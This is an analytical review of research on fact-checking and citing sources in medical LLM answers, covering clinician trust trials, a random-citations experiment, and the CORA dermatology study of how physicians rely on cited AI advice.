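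5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

Step 3 needs a new search because the passages that best match a question about treating a prostate tumour may cover surgery and radiotherapy, but not how long to continue hormone therapy. If the answer gives a duration anyway, those passages can't show whether it is right. Vladika and colleagues found that searching again for each fact caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

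The method also links each fact to the guideline passage that seems most relevant. GPT-4o's first choice was the right passage 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three choices 92% of the time. A tool that showed only the first choice would send the reader to the wrong passage for one fact in four. The citations are also passage-level, so even when the passage is right, the reader has several hundred words to search.

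### How much it improves the answers

Medical experts judged the results on four sets of questions. The numbers of answers in this table come from the published percentages:

| Questions | Total | Faulty facts found | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the method) | 50 | 78% | 66% | 10 | 4 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 6 | 0 |
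| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 5 | 2 |

Outside the tuning set, the method found about half of the faulty facts. It improved more answers than it damaged, and it helped most with the real patient cases from tumour boards. Vladika and colleagues point out that the guidelines contained no ready-made answers to these cases, which left more room for correction. However, the ratings for these cases are less reliable because one member of the research team judged the answers, under a senior colleague's supervision. In the set of 60, four physicians rated the answers independently, without knowing which had been through the checker.

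The paper's abstract reports "up to a 50% overall answer improvement and an 80% hallucination detection rate", but no single system achieved both. GPT-4o achieved the 50% improvement on the tumour-board cases, where it detected only 25% of hallucinations. MedGemma 27B, an open medical model, achieved the 80% detection rate on the questions the researchers used for tuning. Both detection rates are based on very few errors, because at most about 3% of either model's facts were hallucinations.

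A strong model may not need the guidelines to improve its answer. The researchers compared fact-checking with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. They used AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases that scores answers against 1,337 criteria for following medical guidelines. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The score of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, rose from 20.2 to 24.6 with fact-checking but only to 21.0 with self-refine. The two methods did about equally well for recent Gemini models.

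Self-refine may do better with GPT-4o because critiquing the whole answer can reveal omissions, while fact-checking starts from the claims already there. For a strong model, the main reason to use fact-checking is the links, but the whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

### The trust trial

*Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, 21 each. Splitting recommendations into claims linked to guidelines raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Six of the paper's eleven authors had also worked on the fact-checking method.

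The trial reports the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The improvement over baseline was 0.94 for atomic fact-checking and 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making AI advice transparent. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating with fact-checking would be higher than a baseline rating about 75% of the time, compared with 57–64% for the traditional methods and 50% if there were no effect.

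An effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though 21 ratings from one person are not independent. Its cause is less clear. Fact-checking changes the advice in at least two ways, by dividing it into short claims and attaching a source to each, and the headline result combines their effects. A list of short claims may be easier to judge than a paragraph, even without links.

The abstract also gives one figure for trust in all recommendations, with no separate result for wrong ones. If every recommendation in the trial was right, the extra trust was deserved, but we can't learn from the result how clinicians treat errors. If some were wrong, the researchers could answer this more important question by comparing how much trust rose for right and wrong recommendations.

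That comparison matters because the checker missed more than half of the faulty facts in the tumour-board cases. A tool that links every fact would show each of these beside a guideline passage that might seem to confirm it.

### UroBot and ChatGPT

The urology study has a different problem, because its two chatbots differed in much more than their citations. Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, built UroBot, which retrieves source text before it answers. It puts references in the answer and shows previews of the text they point to. Thirty urologists assessed UroBot and ChatGPT on ten cases of urological cancer and said after each case which they preferred:

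| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of the sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. They had good reason to prefer its references, which led to the right subsection and page of the guideline. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% didn't name a specific section of the source.

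But UroBot also gave better advice. It combined GPT-4o with retrieval, according to the review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, and retrieval can improve an answer even if the reader never sees a source. In an earlier test of UroBot, *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model*, access to European urology guidelines raised GPT-4o's average score on 200 exam questions from 77.6% to 88.4%. Specialists would probably notice better advice and trust it more, so the trial can't show how much of their trust came from the citations. A third group that used UroBot with its references hidden would have separated the effect of the citations from the effect of better advice.

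The urologists assessed correctness themselves, so seeing a guideline excerpt next to a recommendation may have made it seem more correct to them. Having judges score the recommendations without seeing any references would avoid this problem.

Still, preferring the more accurate chatbot is sensible, whatever the reason, and it helps a hospital choose between products. But a urologist who already uses UroBot needs to recognise which recommendations are wrong, and participants judged quite a few of them to be wrong. The published results don't show whether participants trusted these less. High ratings for verifiability don't show this either, because a reader can find a source easy to check without checking it.

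Ten cases are also very few. Carl and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may not cover the whole field, and recruiting more urologists would not have fixed that.

### Readers who saw random citations

If readers trust a cited answer because they have looked at the source, a link to an irrelevant page should not increase their trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations.

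Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address when the reader moved the mouse over it. For 110 of the participants who saw citations, the addresses were the top results of a Google search for the answer's text. The researchers call these citations valid, though nobody checked that the pages supported the answers. For the other 87, the addresses came from searches for earlier participants' questions.

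Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, much smaller than the effect Adams and colleagues found. It was barely larger with five citations than with one.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making the citations random reduced that benefit by 0.27, leaving a gain of only 0.13 over no citation. They don't report testing that gain directly, and it is small enough to be chance.

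The penalty itself is odd, however. A reader could discover that a link was random only by moving the mouse over it, and participants did this for just 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, trust in those few answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. In fact, answers with a random citation that someone had checked still averaged 7.55. Much of the penalty is therefore probably a chance difference between two fairly small groups of people, some of whom rate more generously than others. (The published analysis code treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.)

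The conclusion about random citations is still plausible because, for nine in ten answers, readers saw only the numeral. A numeral looks the same whether the address behind it is relevant or random, so if it raised readers' trust, it did so without giving them any evidence.

The extra trust disappeared when readers checked the citations. Answers with a random citation scored slightly lower when readers had checked it than answers with no citation, though the difference could easily be chance. More generally, readers gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. That doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check. Checking also meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which a reader can do without opening the cited page.

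Ding and colleagues expected participants who came across a random citation to trust the next few answers less, but found no significant change. Some participants may not have recognised the link's address as irrelevant. Others may have wrongly dismissed it as a one-off, when in fact all their links were random.

These readers were members of the public asking whatever they liked, with nothing at stake. Clinicians know their subject and have more reason to check the sources. UroBot's previews also seem a better design than numerals, because they show readers part of the source. But clinicians are busy, and if a source is one click away, many will probably treat the numeral as these readers did.

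### When more trust is an improvement

More trust helps patients if clinicians place it in correct recommendations. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that a clinician's trust must be justified by enough reason to think the system reliable. Qazi and colleagues set a similar standard, called trust calibration, under which physicians should match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation.

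Vladika and colleagues use a weaker standard, describing trustworthiness as a combination of explainability, traceability and transparency. They cite the higher ratings in the Adams trial as relevant evidence. A system could meet their standard and still often be wrong. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) takes the better view that transparency can't make up for unreliable evidence, but is valuable if it lets clinicians evaluate the output critically.

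An invented example shows why the overall share of trusted recommendations isn't enough. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and that links raise the number clinicians trust from 27 to 67, about as much as in the Adams trial:

| | Right recommendations trusted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations trusted (of 20) | Total trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without links | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| With links, if clinicians use them to find errors | 64 | 3 | 67 |
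| With links, if they simply reassure | 54 | 13 | 67 |

If a trial reports only the total, readers can't tell the last two rows apart. In the second row, clinicians accept many more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones, while in the third they accept 32 more right ones but also eight more wrong ones.

Even the third row could be an improvement. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, B the average benefit of following one more right recommendation, and H the average harm of following one more wrong one. If trust rises equally for both kinds, and clinicians act on it, patients gain on average when

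p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, put another way, when H/B is less than p/(1 − p). With p = 80%, the limit is 4, so the extra trust does more good than harm as long as a wrong recommendation does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. At UroBot's 73% the limit is 2.7, and at 95% it is 19. Indiscriminate trust therefore becomes easier to defend as models improve. It remains risky where one error can be disastrous, as with a chemotherapy dose.

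This is the best reply to people who worry only about too much trust. Distrust also has a price, because a clinician who rejects good advice may give worse treatment, and one who rechecks everything loses the time the tool was supposed to save. In a study reported in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors that researchers had planted in simulated discharge summaries, while cancer specialists found 47.8% on average. Specialists who ignored the model's warnings would miss many errors that it could have shown them. (How much they should rely on the warnings also depends on how many are false alarms.)

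Some physicians probably distrust AI tools more than they need to. In *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, a survey about gynaecological cancer, physicians gave median ratings of 4 for their general trust in the system's recommendations, 6 for its potential to improve their decisions and 7 for their intention to try it. If links persuade such physicians to use a tool that is usually right, patients may benefit even though the links don't help them catch errors.

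But a higher trust rating doesn't guarantee that clinicians will act differently. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 63 people, who rated how far they trusted AI-written literature reviews without further human checking. The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, and people who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more. The researchers sensibly don't infer that anyone would skip the checking, because the ratings only measure attitudes.

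Research on other kinds of explanation gives some reason to expect the outcome in the third row of the table. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every kind tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which presents the CORA study, reports a similar pattern in physicians' decisions when they judge that a citation supports the advice.

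## Whether citations help physicians reject wrong answers: the CORA study

The two cancer studies asked clinicians how much they trusted cited advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues instead recorded when 46 physicians given such advice replaced their own answer with the AI system's, and how often that was a mistake. A team led from the German Cancer Research Center built the system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), for questions about skin disease.

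### How CORA finds its sources

CORA has three collections to search: 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook, and 7,936 case reports published between 2004 and 2024. It answers a question in five steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3, plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. Software retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning.
3. Qwen3 judges whether these are sufficient to answer the question. If not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
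4. Another model ranks everything found and keeps the ten best passages.
5. An answering model chooses an answer using only those passages, and lists the ones it used.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the citations link the chosen option to whole passages. This is coarser than linking one sentence to another. The citations may also be correct without being faithful, if the model chose its answer without relying on the passages.

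### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Chanda and colleagues tested five answering models on 4,855 multiple-choice exam questions and 998 open questions based on recent case reports. Those reports first appeared in 2025 or later, after every model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised them. The comparison covers only the questions with a step 3 verdict of "sufficient", which were 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of the open questions.

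| Answering model | Gain from CORA, exam questions | New cases, model alone | New cases, with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 points | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 points | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 points | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 points | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 points | 37.5% | 60.2% |

Every model gained more on the new cases than on the exam questions, possibly because the exam questions are public and many were in the models' training data. But the new cases also required free-text answers, and for these cases CORA searched the case reports instead of the guidelines and the textbook. These differences may also have contributed to the larger gains.

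Including only "sufficient" questions makes the system look better, because it leaves out the questions its collection could not answer. If retrieval made no difference on those, Llama 4's gain would shrink to about 0.6 points on all the exam questions and 4.8 points on all the new cases. The gain could be even smaller, since irrelevant passages can distract a model, as they did in the ALCE experiments. According to the paper, its results apply only when the collection contains relevant evidence. A clinician seeing a patient doesn't know in advance whether it does.

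### The reader study

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 33 of them had at least four years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 of the exam questions, which makes 736 decisions. The researchers used Llama 4 as the answering model because a hospital can run it on its own computers. For each question, a physician did three things in a fixed order:

1. They chose an answer alone.
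2. They saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated each passage as supporting that answer or not.
3. They kept their first answer or changed it.

Physicians could not skip a rating, and a reminder above each one told them to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. A model that was not given CORA's chosen option highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage so that physicians would not overlook them in a long text. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a famous source couldn't sway the ratings.

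These physicians checked far more than ordinary readers do. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at the address behind a citation for about one answer in ten. When a physician in the CORA study accepted a wrong answer, simple neglect of the citations was not the reason. (A compulsory rating doesn't guarantee careful reading, though. The researchers expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per question for all three steps.)

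Accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% confidence interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%). Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Between them they corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The published counts are enough to work out a fuller breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
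|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who always copied it would have done better than the group's actual 82.6%. Physicians who accepted all of its right advice and none of its wrong advice would have reached 94%.

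A weakness of the design is that every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. But in the 44 decisions in the last row, where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician who reconsidered reached the right answer. Reconsideration alone probably contributed little, although CORA's wrong answers may have reinforced some physicians' mistakes.

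The six answers in the top row that changed from right to wrong are odd, because CORA had also been right. The physicians may have made slips, or the cited passages may have been poor enough to make them abandon a correct answer.

### Two rates of reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured it with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

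- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

From the table, relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%), and relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignored it the reverse, so these physicians were using some judgement.

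The rates leave out every case in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong to begin with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that when both give the right answer, the result is the same whether the person weighed the advice well or merely had the same opinion. Leaving out these cases also hides shared errors. The CORA study had 44 of them, more than twice the 17 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

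### Reliance with and without perceived support

The physicians' behaviour differed greatly depending on whether they had rated at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer:

| Behaviour | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121: 76.9% (67.8% to 84.9%) | 17 of 50: 34.0% (20.8% to 47.7%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23: 34.8% (17.2% to 52.6%) | 23 of 25: 92.0% (79.2% to 100%) |

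Physicians who saw support for correct advice followed it more than twice as often as those who saw none. When the advice was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they saw support for the advice, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw none.

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they gave up their own answer in 77% of cases where CORA was right and 65% where it was wrong. The 12-point gap could be due to chance (a rough 95% interval runs from −9 to 33), so there is little sign that these physicians could still tell good advice from bad.

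The paper's percentages imply that physicians saw support for about 81% of CORA's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A "not supported" rating was therefore a useful warning, but physicians gave it to only half of the wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues call this mismatch "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the support physicians perceive doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct.

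By simple count, the physicians lost more right answers by relying too little on CORA than by relying too much, although the paper treats false reliance as the main danger. They rejected right advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice 17 times. Even deferring to apparent support was usually the right choice. In the 144 cases where a physician saw support and only one of them, the physician or CORA, was right, CORA was right in 121.

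There is still good reason to worry more about the 17 cases, because hospitals count on the physician to catch the system's errors, and in these cases the physician had the right answer and abandoned it. An exam score also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake would do to a patient.

### On-topic passages that don't prove the answer

A cited passage can name the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is right. In an invented exam question, a woman has had red cheeks with small visible vessels for two years, but no spots. Which treatment should she put on her skin? The system answers "ivermectin cream" and cites the passage "Ivermectin cream is a first-line treatment for papulopustular rosacea."

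The passage is true, but it is about papulopustular rosacea, the type with spots, and the patient has rosacea without spots. A better answer is brimonidine gel, which narrows the blood vessels and reduces the redness. A physician who first chose brimonidine might see "rosacea" and "first-line" next to the system's answer and conclude that their choice went against a guideline.

This mistake is especially easy to make when a question asks for the best option, because the answer is a comparison. A passage showing that one treatment works doesn't show that it is better than the other three on the list. To prove the answer, a source would have to cover the alternatives, or patients exactly like this one. The highlighting may have made the mistake more likely, because it marked sentences that were relevant, whether or not they proved the answer.

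Chanda and colleagues argue that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer. This is slightly too strong, because a source can be mistaken or out of date, and so can an exam's answer key. In such a case, a physician who rated the passage as supportive would have judged it correctly. The researchers would have to check each of the 23 cases to know how many were like that.

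Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians catch errors when every individual citation is accurate. CORA provides some, because the model drew wrong conclusions from passages in real guidelines and a real textbook.

### Did the citations cause the false reliance?

Physicians, not the researchers, decided which answers appeared supported, and they did so after seeing CORA's answer. The pattern in the table could therefore have another explanation. Suppose a physician hesitates between B and C, picks B, and then sees that CORA chose C. Already inclined towards C, the physician reads the passages charitably, marks one as supportive and switches. A colleague who is certain of B reads the same passages critically, marks none as supportive and stays with B. Their decisions would produce the same pattern even if the passages had influenced neither of them.

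Physicians' first opinions may have influenced their ratings. When CORA was right, physicians who had chosen the same answer saw support about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had chosen a wrong answer. (These figures are also back-calculated from the published percentages.) Harder questions may have had poorer passages, which would explain some of the gap.

Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, so a reanalysis could check whether two physicians' ratings predict whether the third accepts a wrong answer. This could help because the third physician's hesitation can't have affected the other two's ratings. The paper doesn't report this analysis, but the data are public.

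The key group is also small, with only 23 decisions. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain. The true rate at which physicians reject wrong advice that seems supported could be one in six or one in two.

The most important gap is that nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. On the exam questions, Llama 4 was only 1.4 points more accurate with retrieval than without it, so physicians might have gained nearly as much from seeing the answer letter alone. They might also have accepted a wrong letter just as often without citations. With citations, they resisted wrong advice 65% of the time overall. The results are consistent with a rate of 50% without citations, which would mean the citations protected physicians, or 80%, which would mean the citations did harm.

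### Experiments that varied the evidence

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did include answers without sources. They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time. Some answers had three links to web pages, and some had an explanation:

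| Answer shown | Agreed, no links | Agreed, with links |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, whereas an explanation raised agreement with both. People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. When the answer was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link got the question right, compared with 24% of those who didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, because people chose whether to click.

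The two studies used different kinds of sources, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of CORA's. Kim and colleagues linked to pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that it contradicted the AI. CORA showed the passages that its model had listed for its own answer. A source picked because it fits a claim is more likely to hide an error than one that could contradict the claim.

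People often open evidence that is put in front of them but still accept some wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents available in the same window. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants still accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, along with 73.4% of the right ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

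Other kinds of explanation have produced patterns like the one in CORA. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Overall scores for appropriate reliance rose, but there was no evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

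### From exam questions to summaries

The CORA results don't apply directly to summaries of patient records. Many claims in a summary are plain facts, which a reader can check without comparing treatments. On-topic sentences can mislead there too, but the context usually shows whether the claim is correct. CORA's task is closer to using a literature tool such as OpenEvidence, where the reader has to decide whether general evidence fits a particular patient.

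In another respect, the physicians' task was easier than reading a summary, because each had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's and so had a view to defend. Psychologists call this design cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that have improved appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, however, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so the evidence on professionals is thin. Someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's record has no first answer and may be easier to mislead.

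### The experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately. Right and wrong answers would each appear with evidence that supports them, evidence that is merely on topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence at all. For the rosacea question, the eight combinations might look like this (the passages are invented):

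| Evidence | Right answer: brimonidine gel | Wrong answer: ivermectin cream |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | "Brimonidine gel reduces persistent redness in rosacea." | Needs a mistaken or outdated source |
| On topic only | "Brimonidine acts on receptors in the vessel wall." | "Ivermectin cream is a first-line treatment for papulopustular rosacea." |
| Contradicts the answer | Needs a mistaken or outdated source | "Ivermectin does not relieve redness in patients without spots." |
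| None | Answer alone | Answer alone |

The most important comparison is in the right-hand column, between on-topic evidence and no evidence. If physicians resist the wrong answer less often when it comes with the on-topic passage, the passage caused the drop, because the researchers, not the physicians, decided who would see it. The two cells that need a bad source are also worth including, because a clinician could face the same situation with a superseded guideline.

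Such a trial is feasible. To detect a fall in resistance from 65% to 50% with the usual 80% power, it would need roughly 170 decisions in each of those two cells from physicians who were right at first, and somewhat more because each physician would answer several questions. The researchers would have to plant the errors, because CORA's natural mistakes yielded only 48 usable decisions out of 736, and a system that was right 95% of the time would yield about 19.

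### Design remedies

The paper suggests three designs to test. One is to warn the reader when retrieval was weak. CORA already does a similar check in step 3, but every question in the reader study had passed it, and 12.5% of the answers that physicians saw were wrong. A warning based on that check would have flagged none of them, so a useful warning would need a stricter check.

Another option is to tell the reader whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. This addresses the central problem, but it depends on an automatic judge that can tell the two apart, and a mistaken label of "proves the answer" could be more persuasive than the passage. Readers may also fail to act on a correct label. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in the papers and marked the claims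 without support. The participants trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much when they edited it. Time pressure and a cluttered screen seem to have contributed. A simpler signal, such as the traffic lights that Qazi and colleagues tested, may work better.

The remaining suggestion is to require an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. The physicians in this study had just checked each passage, yet they still abandoned the 15 correct answers. Some may even have felt bound to follow CORA after declaring that a passage supported it. It might be better to have physicians identify what in the passage rules out their own answer. For the rosacea patient, nothing does, since the passage never mentions brimonidine.

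The way advice is presented can affect whether physicians follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to receive either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of several formats, none of which included citations. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80% of the time if it came as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, but about 30% of the time if it came as a single diagnosis or with step-by-step reasoning. Some of that gap may reflect how plausible the particular errors were, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats.
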